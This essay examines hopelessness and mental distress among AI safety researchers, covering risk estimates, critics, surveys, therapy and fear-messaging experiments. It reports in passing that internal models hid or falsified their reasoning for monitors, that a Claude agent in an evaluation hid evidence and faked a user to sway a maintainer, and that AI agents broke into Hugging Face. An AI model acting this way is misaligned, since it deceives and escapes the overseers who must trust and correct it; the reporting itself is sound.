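|---|---|---|---|
| about 10% | AI takeover | one year | none |
| significantly more than 10% | AI takeover | one year | developers go full speed ahead without serious precautions |
| about 1 in 3 | someone builds superintelligence | one year | development doesn't slow |
| "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years | development continues as fast as possible |

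Wells's subtitle for the article, "AI will probably kill most of us, a top AI researcher said", goes further than the quoted passages. The coin flip refers to the chance of a takeover if nobody slows down, and Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if one happened. He did tell the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die, but the most likely cause of death can have a probability below half. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for only about a quarter of deaths there. AI could be the most likely single cause at 30%, and most of the audience would still die of something else. Axios had remarked in September that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" that sounds foreign to most people, and a good deal of the apparent despair may come from restating their claims in everyday language.

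Christiano also asked AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He argued that a company may later need to slow down because its systems are becoming dangerous, and that slowing down would achieve little if a rival had already stolen its methods and could race ahead. He thought fixing security would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people share his view, but considered a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. He sits on OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

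His view of the technical problem is bleak. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and the remaining hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves during the period of rapid progress. Still, his estimates are worse if developers hurry, and he asked people to react immediately. That makes his warning the clearest of the group, even though some of his estimates are among its worst.

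Hinton's own remarks at the lectures were closer to regret. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton said he and his colleagues had assumed for most of his career that it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

### What staff told Axios

Two weeks after the lectures, more than two dozen people told Axios about arguments inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Those models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some had also hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

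Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Those in the second group may have despaired of making such models safe, but wanting the companies to stop implies that they thought stopping would help. One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. This forecast is also conditional, because the companies might decide not to build such models.

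Much of the rest is better described as fear. Employees were afraid that executives would put profit before safety, and several thought the executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. It said it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

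Axios had many sources for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, so "many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. Those who talk to reporters about safety are also probably more worried than their colleagues.

### Critics who blame the industry or the times

Some outsiders think the whole discussion rests on a mistake. Philip Ball, a British science writer, argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. Ball writes that technology companies have for years promoted their founders as geniuses whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. People who accept this also accept that the founders know best how dangerous their inventions are. Journalists therefore reported what Coxon and Hubinger believed without asking where the belief came from. Ball thinks that even arguing over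 whether the chance of extinction is 10% or 1% concedes too much.

Ball suspects that the industry has come to believe its own myth, which would make the speakers' fear sincere but mistaken.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" because it depends on rapidly self-improving AI and superintelligence, neither of which exists. Hamiel thinks people who predict doom mostly listen to one another and gain attention by being more extreme. Hamiel also argues that AI companies have no reason to object, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone sounds like a good investment. Hamiel calls this the "human extinction humble brag" and advises readers to ask anyone who predicts extinction exactly how it would happen.

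Coxon answered the charge of marketing by telling Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That rules out one motive for him, but the companies could still be using alarm as marketing. The anonymous employees' statements in November are harder to explain as advertising, since they accused the employees' own executives of underestimating the danger.

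The demand for a mechanism is a good one, but some pessimists have met it. "AI 2027" described a superintelligent AI that kills most people with biological weapons in 2030, and Christiano talked Patel through a concrete way that AI could take over. Such stories show how a catastrophe might happen, though every added detail makes a particular story less likely to come true. Christiano also gave a smaller, real example from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub and then ran into a human maintainer. According to Field, the agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to persuade the maintainer that its request was reasonable. This is very far from extinction, but it does count against Hamiel's confidence that people would easily notice a system going wrong.

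There is some evidence against the idea that the industry is the main source of the fear. RAI's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, in the survey where 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their top worry, the share was about the same in universities as in companies. If companies were teaching their staff to expect extinction, their share would probably be higher. But few respondents work at the handful of companies Ball and Hamiel have in mind, so Ball and Hamiel could still be right about OpenAI and Anthropic.

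People also ask why anyone who fears extinction would keep building AI. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, answers that many researchers think an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it. If somebody is going to build one regardless, they may feel obliged to build it first. This reasoning makes their work consistent with their fear, but they also have a financial incentive to accept it, since the industry pays them very well.

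Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, offers a different explanation, which applies whether or not the danger is real. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026), Torres describes an "existential mood", a public mood that arises from what people in a given period take for granted about extinction. They may assume it is impossible, possible but remote, or likely and soon. For most of Western history, nearly everyone thought humanity was indestructible. That began to change in the nineteenth century. After physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s, many educated people came to feel that everything humanity had made would eventually perish.

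The title is what a political scientist said around 2017, about five years before ChatGPT, when Torres asked how he was doing. Sharma's letter also describes interconnected crises. Some of what sounds like despair about AI may therefore be a more general despair now directed at AI, and it might persist even after good news about alignment. But widespread despair can also be an accurate response to events, and Torres thinks the world's situation has got worse.

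### "Doomer" as an insult

Almost all these speakers have had to deal with the word "doomer". The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, calls it Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. In 80,000 Hours' *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), she says it suggests a pessimistic, "low agency" person who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Founders with slogans about automating all human labour get status instead. Sun thinks this leads impressionable young people to work on making AI more capable rather than on making it safe. Politicians and lobbyists in Washington use the word as an effective insult, and journalists have borrowed it to mock people. When Coxon began giving interviews, Gizmodo ran the headline *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*.

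A label like this probably affects who speaks. Hinton, who had left Google, and Coxon, once he had decided to leave the industry, had less to lose than an engineer hoping for promotion or a founder looking for investors. Sun's interviews suggest that people are franker in private. When she asked researchers off the record what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all of them said they had no idea, and that few jobs might be left. Their answers were about work, not extinction, but companies rarely say such things in their advertising. Sun thinks technical safety researchers are better protected than people in policy or journalism, partly because pioneers such as Hinton share their concern.

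The insult may also change what people say. It implies that they are passive, so anyone who admits to having given up seems to confirm it. A researcher in despair has a reason to present that despair as a call to action, or to keep quiet. Other pressures favor bleaker statements, since reporters give more space to bleak quotations and a hopeful member of a group where everyone expects catastrophe may seem naive. Nobody knows which pressures are stronger, so we can't correct for them.

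For this reason, we can't infer how common despair is from the number of public statements. Suppose two companies each employ 1,000 researchers, with 20 in despair at the first and 200 at the second. If a tenth of those in despair say so publicly at the first company and a hundredth do at the second, outsiders will see two statements from each.

It is just as hard to tell from public statements what despair does to people. Someone who resigns may be acting on a forecast, exhaustion, a quarrel with a manager or a better offer, and a resignation letter contains only the reasons its author chose to give. Stanciuc notes that Coxon found the argument for staying in the race too weak to justify continuing to work, while Hubinger accepted it. The two publicly agreed about the danger within a day of each other, but Coxon left the industry and Hubinger continued to lead alignment science at Anthropic.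 They may have felt very differently about the same forecast, or felt much the same and disagreed about where they could do some good.

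## Surveys and therapists' reports of distress in the field

In 2026, a team led by Spencer Greenberg, who founded the psychology website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and related causes. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Each question got between about 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

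### What the 2026 survey found

The team gave respondents a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they had experienced in their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Difficulty | Share who reported it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
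| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Of the respondents, 52% said these difficulties reduced their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But Greenberg said very few had the symptom pattern of major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, though he gave no percentage. Most respondents seem to have been under strain but still able to work.

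Hopelessness was one of the less common complaints, and the 29% figure probably overstates it. The team combined it with depression because the two often occur together, so some people may have chosen that answer because of depression unrelated to AI. An animal welfare worker may have chosen it because of factory farms.

The 29% figure may also be too low. The team surveyed people who were still working on these problems, and those who had lost all hope may already have left. Rodriguez (2026) notes that she and Greenberg recorded the conversation in mid-June, so the answers came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon resigned. Hopelessness may have become more common since then.

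With only about 80 respondents, chance alone could move each figure by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the order of the five most common complaints means little. The gap between 68% and 29% is too large to be chance. A bigger problem is that people chose whether to answer, and those who were struggling may have been keener to take part or too exhausted to respond.

### What therapists describe

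Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They told her some patients feel a high at first because they have found important work that few others take seriously. Later they can enter a permanent, low-level state of emergency, checking the news compulsively and feeling unable to stop working. Over time this can turn into burnout, often in cycles of frantic effort and collapse. Some also become hopeless as they realise the problem is harder than they had thought. If that usually takes years, a survey of people fairly new to the field would miss some of it.

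The psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, describes six people, with details changed to keep them anonymous. Alex is an engineer at a startup that is trying to slow ageing. He expects advanced AI either to destroy humanity or to create a utopia in which nobody ages. His job seems pointless in both cases, so he quits. He also wonders whether he should invest, exercise or even floss his teeth. Good news about alignment wouldn't make his old job seem worthwhile again, because it would still seem pointless in a utopia. Expecting enormous change can make people's ordinary plans seem pointless, whether or not they despair.

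Bella is anxious about AI, and her therapist treats the fear as irrational. This makes her more anxious, because now even her therapist doesn't understand her. Greenberg explained how this can happen in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In one common exercise, a patient upset that a friend hasn't texted back might identify the underlying thought, "My friend doesn't like me anymore", and list the evidence for and against it. The evidence for it is often weak, and the patient feels better. But someone who has spent years reading about AI risk has already considered the evidence and decided that the danger is real. If the therapist insists on the exercise, the two of them may spend the session arguing about AI.

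A therapist can still help with what the patient does about the fear. Greenberg has a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend constantly checks the weather reports and cancels if they look doubtful, so he never learns that flying is safe even when he doesn't check. Rodriguez objected that flying is safe and advanced AI may not be. But reading every post about AI doesn't make anyone safer, so a patient and therapist can work on the checking without agreeing on p(doom) or on how much worry the danger deserves.

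Chang, another of Ivanov's cases, works at an AI lab, where he studies how models compute their answers. AI safety has become a large part of his identity. He follows it constantly online and has a tattoo of a paperclip, after a thought experiment in which an AI destroys the world to make paperclips. He lives far from other people in the field, and when he talked about alignment at his aunt's birthday party, his family was only mildly curious. Someone in his position has little else to support him when the work goes badly. Greenberg thinks that when people neglect values such as friendship or pleasure, they feel the lack more strongly over time, and that this is one cause of burnout.

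The remaining three cases are a student who never stops working and burns out, a graduate whom every AI safety organisation rejects, and a computer scientist who starts to doubt her own worries because many experts don't share them. Overwork and rejection could happen in any competitive profession, though Ivanov presents all six problems as specific to AI safety. The cases illustrate problems a therapist may see but don't show how common they are.

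### Woods's claim that burnout comes from lost hope

Kat Woods, who writes about AI safety, argues in *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* that burnout and depression in the field usually come from "a lack of hope" and not from overwork. In her view, people are working on something they don't think will succeed, and they expect to die if it fails. She bases this on people she knows, many of whom took weeks or months off and had exactly the same problem when they returned.

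The survey is evidence against the word "usually". Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression had also burned out, they would make up only 29 of every 59 people with burnout, or about 49%. If burnout and hopelessness were unrelated, only 29% of burned-out people would also have felt hopeless. The real figure is probably between 29% and 49%, and in some of these cases the burnout will have caused the hopelessness.

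This test isn't decisive, because Woods was writing only about AI safety, the survey covered several causes, and chance could easily turn 49% into a small majority. But her claim would be right only if nearly all the hopeless people were also burned out and hopelessness was nearly always the cause. The most common complaint, trouble switching off, sounds more like overwork. Time off would also fail to help someone whose problem was a hostile manager or a contract about to run out.

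Woods suggests two useful checks for people who want to know whether hopelessness is causing their depression or the other way round. They can ask whether they also feel hopeless about other things, in which case the hopelessness is probably a symptom of their mood. They can also compare when they became pessimistic about AI with when they became depressed. Someone who has given AI safety poor odds for five years, and felt fine for the first four, should probably look for something else that changed in the fifth. The second check can mislead, because people may hold a belief for years before something, such as the birth of a child, makes it distress them.

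For people whose problem really is hopelessness, she recommends choosing work they would enjoy even if it failed and spending a few minutes a day imagining success. She thinks people absorb beliefs from those around them, so she also suggests seeing more of hopeful people and asking hopeless friends to talk about their hopelessness less for a while. But someone who seeks out hopeful people may become more optimistic without having learned anything about AI. Bloom's rules for coping are meant to exclude that kind of comfort.

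The survey also contains some evidence that work can restore hope. Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the questionnaire had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health. At least one said hopelessness had been among their biggest problems until the work largely resolved it. Woods, by contrast, describes people whose work makes them hopeless.

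Greenberg connected this to behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients schedule activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and afterwards rate how much they did. The ratings are usually higher than the predictions. People can therefore start to feel better without first deciding whether life has meaning or humanity will survive. The survey probably makes work look more helpful than it is, though, because people who felt worse because of their work are more likely to have left.

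### The comparison with academia

Bene, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether AI safety work is unusually harmful to the people who do it. Bene accepted that some of the distress comes from facing extinction, but thought this explanation was "also flattering" to the people who give it. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers might explain much of the distress, as they do among young academics. To check, Bene had an AI model look for similar figures on PhD students and postdocs.

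The academic figures came from several sources, including surveys by the journal Nature. For depression and anxiety, Bene drew partly on *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which combined earlier studies of PhD students. The loneliness figure came from *Doctoral researchers’ mental health and PhD training satisfaction* (Naumann, Matyjek and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin.

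| Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 68% had trouble switching off | 78% | PhD students who put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns |
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% | PhD students above a questionnaire's cutoff for anxiety |
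| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% | PhD students above a questionnaire's cutoff for depression |
| 32% reported loneliness or isolation | 24% | Doctoral researchers who were severely or very severely lonely |

The last four academic figures match the original studies, but the figures in each pair don't measure quite the same thing. Anyone who worries about work could report "anxiety or worry" to Greenberg's team, while the 17% counts only students with clinically significant symptoms. The gap between 54% and 17% therefore doesn't show that people working on existential risk are three times as anxious. Timing also complicates the comparisons, because Nature surveyed the postdocs during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Naumann and colleagues collected their data in early 2021, when Berlin had been under a strict lockdown for almost two months.

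Results also vary widely among studies of academia. The 24% for depression is an average over 16 studies and 23,469 students, with individual studies ranging from 10% to 47%. A more recent study, *Exploring relationships between self-compassion, impostor phenomenon, and mental health among doctoral students*, found that 57% of participants were above the cutoff for moderate to severe depression and 34% were above the cutoff for anxiety. In Berlin the figures were 21% and 4%. AI safety can therefore look better or worse than academia, depending on which study is used for comparison.

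The fairest comparison, which Bene didn't make, may be with PhD students. Questionnaires identified depression in an average of 24% of them and anxiety in 17%, while Greenberg said very few of his respondents had the pattern of a clinical disorder. Satinsky and colleagues point out that such questionnaires identify about twice as many cases of depression as clinical interviews do, but halving the PhD students' rate to about 12% still leaves more than "very few". So people who work on existential risk may have better mental health than PhD students, provided Greenberg's team used similar cutoffs. This is some evidence against the idea that expecting catastrophe does exceptional harm, though the survey may have missed the people harmed most.

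### Insecure work in AI safety

Another commenter replied that the comparison proved the opposite of what Bene thought. Academia has bad pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety is fairly well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without these problems, something else must be distressing them, and the most obvious candidate is the prospect of catastrophe.

Bene answered that many people in AI safety don't have secure jobs. One estimate put full-time staff at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, while people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because many fellowships are short or part-time and several people can hold the same post in a year, but they suggest that temporary work is a normal part of a career in the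 field. Many positions last only three to five months, or even nine to twelve weeks, and then the person has to apply for another fellowship, a grant or a job.

MATS, one of the largest of these programmes, accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and 4–7% more recently. It followed one group of 18 people for five months after their extended fellowships ended. Six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes, three had jobs at established organisations and three were unemployed. The group is too small to give a reliable unemployment rate, but its outcomes resemble those of many postdocs. Bene conceded that some fellowships pay well, so the resemblance is mainly in job insecurity.

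This answers the commenter's argument about funding, because a field can have plenty of money and still offer few stable jobs. It doesn't show that job insecurity causes most of the distress. A researcher on a three-month contract who expects extinction within ten years has both problems, and each may make the other worse. If she thinks there is little time left, six months of unemployment takes away scarce working time as well as her salary.

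### What data could separate the causes

A useful study would record each person's p(doom), including the outcome and time span it refers to, along with their contract, income, hours and mental health. Suppose burnout affects 20% of people with secure jobs and a low p(doom) and 22% of those with secure jobs and a high p(doom), while the figures for people on short contracts are 40% and 42%. Insecure work would then explain almost all the difference. If the figures were instead 20% and 40% in secure jobs and 22% and 42% on short contracts, expecting catastrophe would matter much more.

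Such a study would need more people than Greenberg's team had. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 40% burnout. But the team could make a rough start with its existing data by comparing respondents who work on AI with those who work on animal welfare. People in animal welfare also face enormous suffering and a small job market, but their work doesn't require them to think that everyone may soon die. If they were just as distressed, the expectation of extinction would seem less important as a cause.

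Two studies of academics could serve as models for the larger project. *Personal, social and relational predictors of UK postgraduate researcher mental health problems* tested many possible causes together, including workload, loneliness and relationships with supervisors. Perfectionism, imposter thoughts and a lack of closeness with supervisors were the strongest and most consistent predictors of symptoms. Naumann and colleagues found that dissatisfaction with PhD training was the most prominent predictor of poor mental health. They also found more burnout among people doing individual doctorates than among those in structured programmes, which suggests that a study of AI safety researchers should look at independent ones separately.

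Both studies measured everyone only once, so they can't show what came first. A bad training experience may cause burnout, but burned-out students may also judge the same training more harshly. The same problem applies to p(doom), since depression can make the future look worse. Researchers could find out which came first by following people over time.

Researchers could also compare applicants who narrowly won a permanent job with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI beforehand, so a later difference in distress would probably come from the job. Alarming AI news changes what people expect without immediately changing their employment contracts, so a survey that happened to be running before and after the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could have shown how much those expectations affect distress.

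### Help on offer

What would help depends on the cause of the distress. Organisations could reduce distress from insecure work by offering longer contracts, which therapy cannot replace. Bene points out that changing how the field employs people could help everyone at once, while the cost of individual support grows with the number of workers. People whose main problem is grief or fear about extinction would still need someone to talk to.

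Existing help includes the written advice collected in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a directory for effective altruists that lists about 80 therapists and coaches, and community health managers at some fellowships. A shortage of providers may not be the main problem, since one coach who has worked with effective altruists for nearly five years reported receiving only about a dozen inquiries from them outside conferences. Someone who had looked for a therapist didn't find the existing directories very useful, so people may be struggling to find a provider who suits them.

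Respondents to Greenberg's survey who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say these had helped most. When asked what they would tell a newcomer, many gave ordinary advice that does not depend on a person's p(doom). They recommended working at a sustainable pace, having friends outside the field, and getting help at the first signs of trouble, such as poor sleep or waking up stressed, instead of waiting for burnout.

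Rethink Wellbeing, a nonprofit, runs free online groups in which participants practise CBT together under the guidance of trained peers. It planned to prioritise people in AI safety for the groups starting in November 2026. Its operations lead wrote that participants in earlier groups seemed to gain four to eight hours of productivity a week. Those groups were for effective altruists and other ambitious altruists in general, and she didn't mention a comparison group.

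Without such a comparison, the gain is hard to interpret, because people tend to join a support group when they feel unusually bad, and many would have felt better two months later anyway. Those who drop out because the group isn't helping may never fill in the final questionnaire. Rethink Wellbeing could test the programme by randomly choosing which applicants start immediately and which wait three months, then comparing the two groups before the second one starts. Peer groups may well be worth running even if the true gain is one hour a week, since they cost little and trained lay people can reach many more patients than the available clinicians can.

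Some of the numbers used to argue for more spending are equally rough. One forum writer asked an AI model how much of its output the AI safety field loses to mental health problems and got an estimate of 6–7%. The writer had only skimmed the model's reasoning but guessed that the real loss was larger. The survey gives better grounds for concern, because 52% of respondents reported at least a moderate loss of effectiveness.

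### When colleagues are also the therapists

Peer support has a particular danger in a small field. When a LessWrong writer proposed more psychological help for AI safety researchers, a commenter warned that people in this community often get their mental health support from their own research group. The commenter was recalling Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), an article in the magazine Asterisk that investigates several rationalist groups that went badly wrong. Rationalists are the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong. Brennan, a rationalist, spoke to ten people associated with such groups and advises readers to "keep your work, housing, and therapy separate".

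The clearest example is Leverage Research, an organisation whose staff developed their own theory of psychology and practised its methods on one another. Some of these "debugging" sessions lasted six hours or more. Researchers lived together and mostly dated and socialised within the group, and when the sessions caused mental health crises, the organisation looked after them. This was apparently compassionate, but many researchers came to depend on Leverage for work, friendship, therapy, food and housing. In some of its research groups, people came to believe in demons and fought each other with occult rituals.

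Few support groups will end like that, but they can do milder harm when members also work, socialize or live together. A researcher who tells her group that she has stopped believing in her project may be telling the person who decides whether to renew her contract. If the group makes her distress worse, she can't leave without losing friends, and perhaps her home. When everyone she confides in expects catastrophe, she also has nobody to notice that her estimate of its likelihood has risen along with her exhaustion.

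Brennan thinks beliefs about AI add to the danger. People convinced that AI may kill everyone, but who can't find a way to help, may see their own depression or procrastination as an obstacle to saving the world. They will then do almost anything to fix it, including joining groups that spend whole days analysing one another's feelings. Brennan recommends giving newcomers realistic expectations about getting a job in AI safety, and not treating their lives as pointless if they never get one. That would also help people like the rejected graduate Ivanov describes.

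Brennan chose groups mainly because they had gone wrong, so the article can't show how often support among colleagues turns harmful. It also includes a case that went well. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined an early rationalist group house, and he got out of bed because he thought the future of the universe depended on it. His housemates helped him learn to program and find a job. Brennan thinks groups tend to stay healthy when they work on practical goals in the outside world, and to go wrong when their members mostly discuss psychology and each other.

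Keeping therapy separate makes it more likely that the therapist will treat the fear as irrational, as Bella's did. The best choice is probably a therapist who knows the field well enough not to need it explained, but who doesn't employ, live with or work alongside the patient. Peer groups could reduce the risk by mixing people from different organisations, keeping managers out and ending after a fixed number of weeks.

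## What experiments show about hopelessness, effort and judgment

Unlike a one-time survey, an experiment could show whether hopelessness reduces people's effort or worsens their judgment, if researchers randomly chose who heard a hopeless message and then compared what each group did. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on people who already expect AI catastrophe. The closest evidence comes from studies of members of the public who read about AI or climate change, laboratory studies of helplessness and mood, and studies of people who had to give up on something they wanted.

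### Messages about AI catastrophe

The most relevant experiment was done for a master's dissertation at Oxford. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. All three warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the risks, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

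The frightening article raised readers' estimates of the risk the most. About 9% of its readers chose the highest point on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for regulation. The hopeful one increased it the most on average, perhaps because its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, but the differences between the articles could easily be due to chance.

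Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about the risks. So fear didn't make people passive, at least in what they said they would do. But the experiment didn't include an article saying that nobody can avoid the danger, which is different from one that describes the danger. It also used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the results. Johanna urges caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

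In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 short messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

Since people were choosing between messages, the result doesn't show whether a warning about extinction makes them do less than they would with no message at all. It may only mean that losing a job is easier to imagine. Neuroscience News describes three experiments with similar results, involving 10,800 participants in total. They read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophe, a source of present harm or a benefit, and were much more concerned about present harm.

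In a footnote, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They offer no data, and most people paralysed by such warnings would not have joined the field. Even if the researchers are right about how newcomers first react, someone who has heard for ten years that every plan will fail may react differently.

The sample closest to people who already expect catastrophe comes from the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, then answered a physicist's questions and objections for about 35. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. Before the talk, 57% of them already put the probability of extinction or severe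 disempowerment at 40% or more if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded.

The mean estimate rose by just six percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from one range to the next. Hearing the bleak case apparently didn't convince people that prevention was pointless, since the share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

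This is weak evidence about effort, though. There was no control group, and attendees may have wanted to please a speaker they had just heard. Agreeing that something should be a global priority takes no effort, and nobody checked what attendees did afterwards. The newcomers' estimates moved the most, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them, so long-standing pessimists may hardly respond to another bleak talk.

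The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* reports that, in experiments in the US and the UK, people came to trust democratic institutions less after being told that AI replaces jobs. The researchers think that telling people AI's future course is still open could counteract this. If the same holds for messages about extinction, a fatalistic warning could weaken trust in the institutions that would have to agree on a halt.

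### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Climate researchers have measured work as well as opinions. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) gave 59,440 people in 63 countries one of 11 short exercises or messages, or a literary passage as a control, with about 5,000 people in each group. One message presented the consequences of climate change as "doom and gloom" and was meant to produce negative emotions.

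Participants then rated their beliefs about climate change and their support for policies, and said whether they would share a fact about it on social media. Finally, they did a tedious task, searching lists of numbers for particular combinations. Each page they finished, up to eight, paid for planting a real tree.

The gloomy message increased people's willingness to share more than any other message did, by 12.1% compared with the control group. The researchers put a 94% probability on the true effect being between 9.8% and 14.6%. But people who read the gloomy message also finished fewer pages of the tree-planting task. Across the whole trial, people finished an average of 5.2 of the eight pages, and about half finished them all.

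Some of the researchers add, in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, that gloom had no overall effect on beliefs or policy support. It seems to have reduced policy support among people who started out sceptical or unsure about climate change.

So a gloomy message can make people talk more and work less, which means the amount of discussion a bleak post provokes is not a reliable sign of its effect on effort. Yudkowsky's 2022 post, for example, drew hundreds of comments, but it could have either increased or reduced the total effort on alignment.

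Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that gloom may have made planting a few trees seem futile, but they didn't measure whether people felt helpless. Participants may instead have simply wanted to finish, since the exercises that reduced tree planting took the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation also reduced tree planting, although it isn't an especially gloomy exercise and increased support for climate policies more than any other.

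The tree task also came last, so people who had already agreed to share something may have felt they had done their part. The researchers doubt this because people who were willing to share also planted more trees. That is weak evidence, since people who care more about the climate would probably do more of both anyway.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to alignment researchers. The exercises reduced tree planting even among people already convinced that climate change is a serious threat, which suggests that prior belief does not protect against the effect. But those people had spent perhaps five minutes on a message and were deciding whether to do a dull task for a stranger. An alignment researcher has chosen a career and has colleagues who expect her at work. She is also one of a few thousand people working on the problem, so she has less reason than a tree planter to think her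 contribution is negligible.

Making people more hopeful doesn't reliably make them act, either. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a randomized trial with 932 participants that compared positive, negative and control videos. The positive group improved on 6 of 11 questions about hope, the control group on 2 and the negative group on none. The trial found no significant differences in what the young people intended to do.

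The climate trial also gives a reason to distrust confident predictions about a message's effects. In a linked experiment, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict the trial's results in the United States. The scientists did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but on tree planting neither group beat simple rules such as assuming that no message would have any effect. Many of the people who said in 2022 that Yudkowsky's post would paralyse or motivate its readers were making a harder prediction with less information.

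### What helplessness turned out to be

The idea that people learn to be helpless comes from an experiment on dogs. In 1967 Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to two groups of eight dogs. The first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second group got the same shocks but could not stop them. A third group of eight got no shocks at this stage. A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a low barrier.

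Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, while none of the dogs that had been able to stop them did that badly. Since both groups had received the same shocks, Seligman and Maier concluded that the passive dogs had learned that nothing they did made any difference. Later researchers found similar effects in students who couldn't turn off a loud noise, and many psychologists came to see the effect as a model of depression.

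Maier and Seligman reversed part of this account in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). Maier and others had spent years tracing the effect in the brains of rats and had found that passivity is the default, unlearned response to prolonged suffering. It depends on a cluster of cells in the brainstem called the dorsal raphe nucleus. But animals can learn that they have control. When they do, part of the prefrontal cortex detects that control and quiets those brainstem cells, and the animal keeps trying.

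In one test, researchers switched off that part of the cortex while rats were learning to stop the shocks. The rats still learned how, but later they became as passive as rats that had never had control. Stopping the shocks protected rats only if the cortex also detected that they had control. In other experiments, rats that had once controlled a stressful event coped better with different ones they couldn't control.

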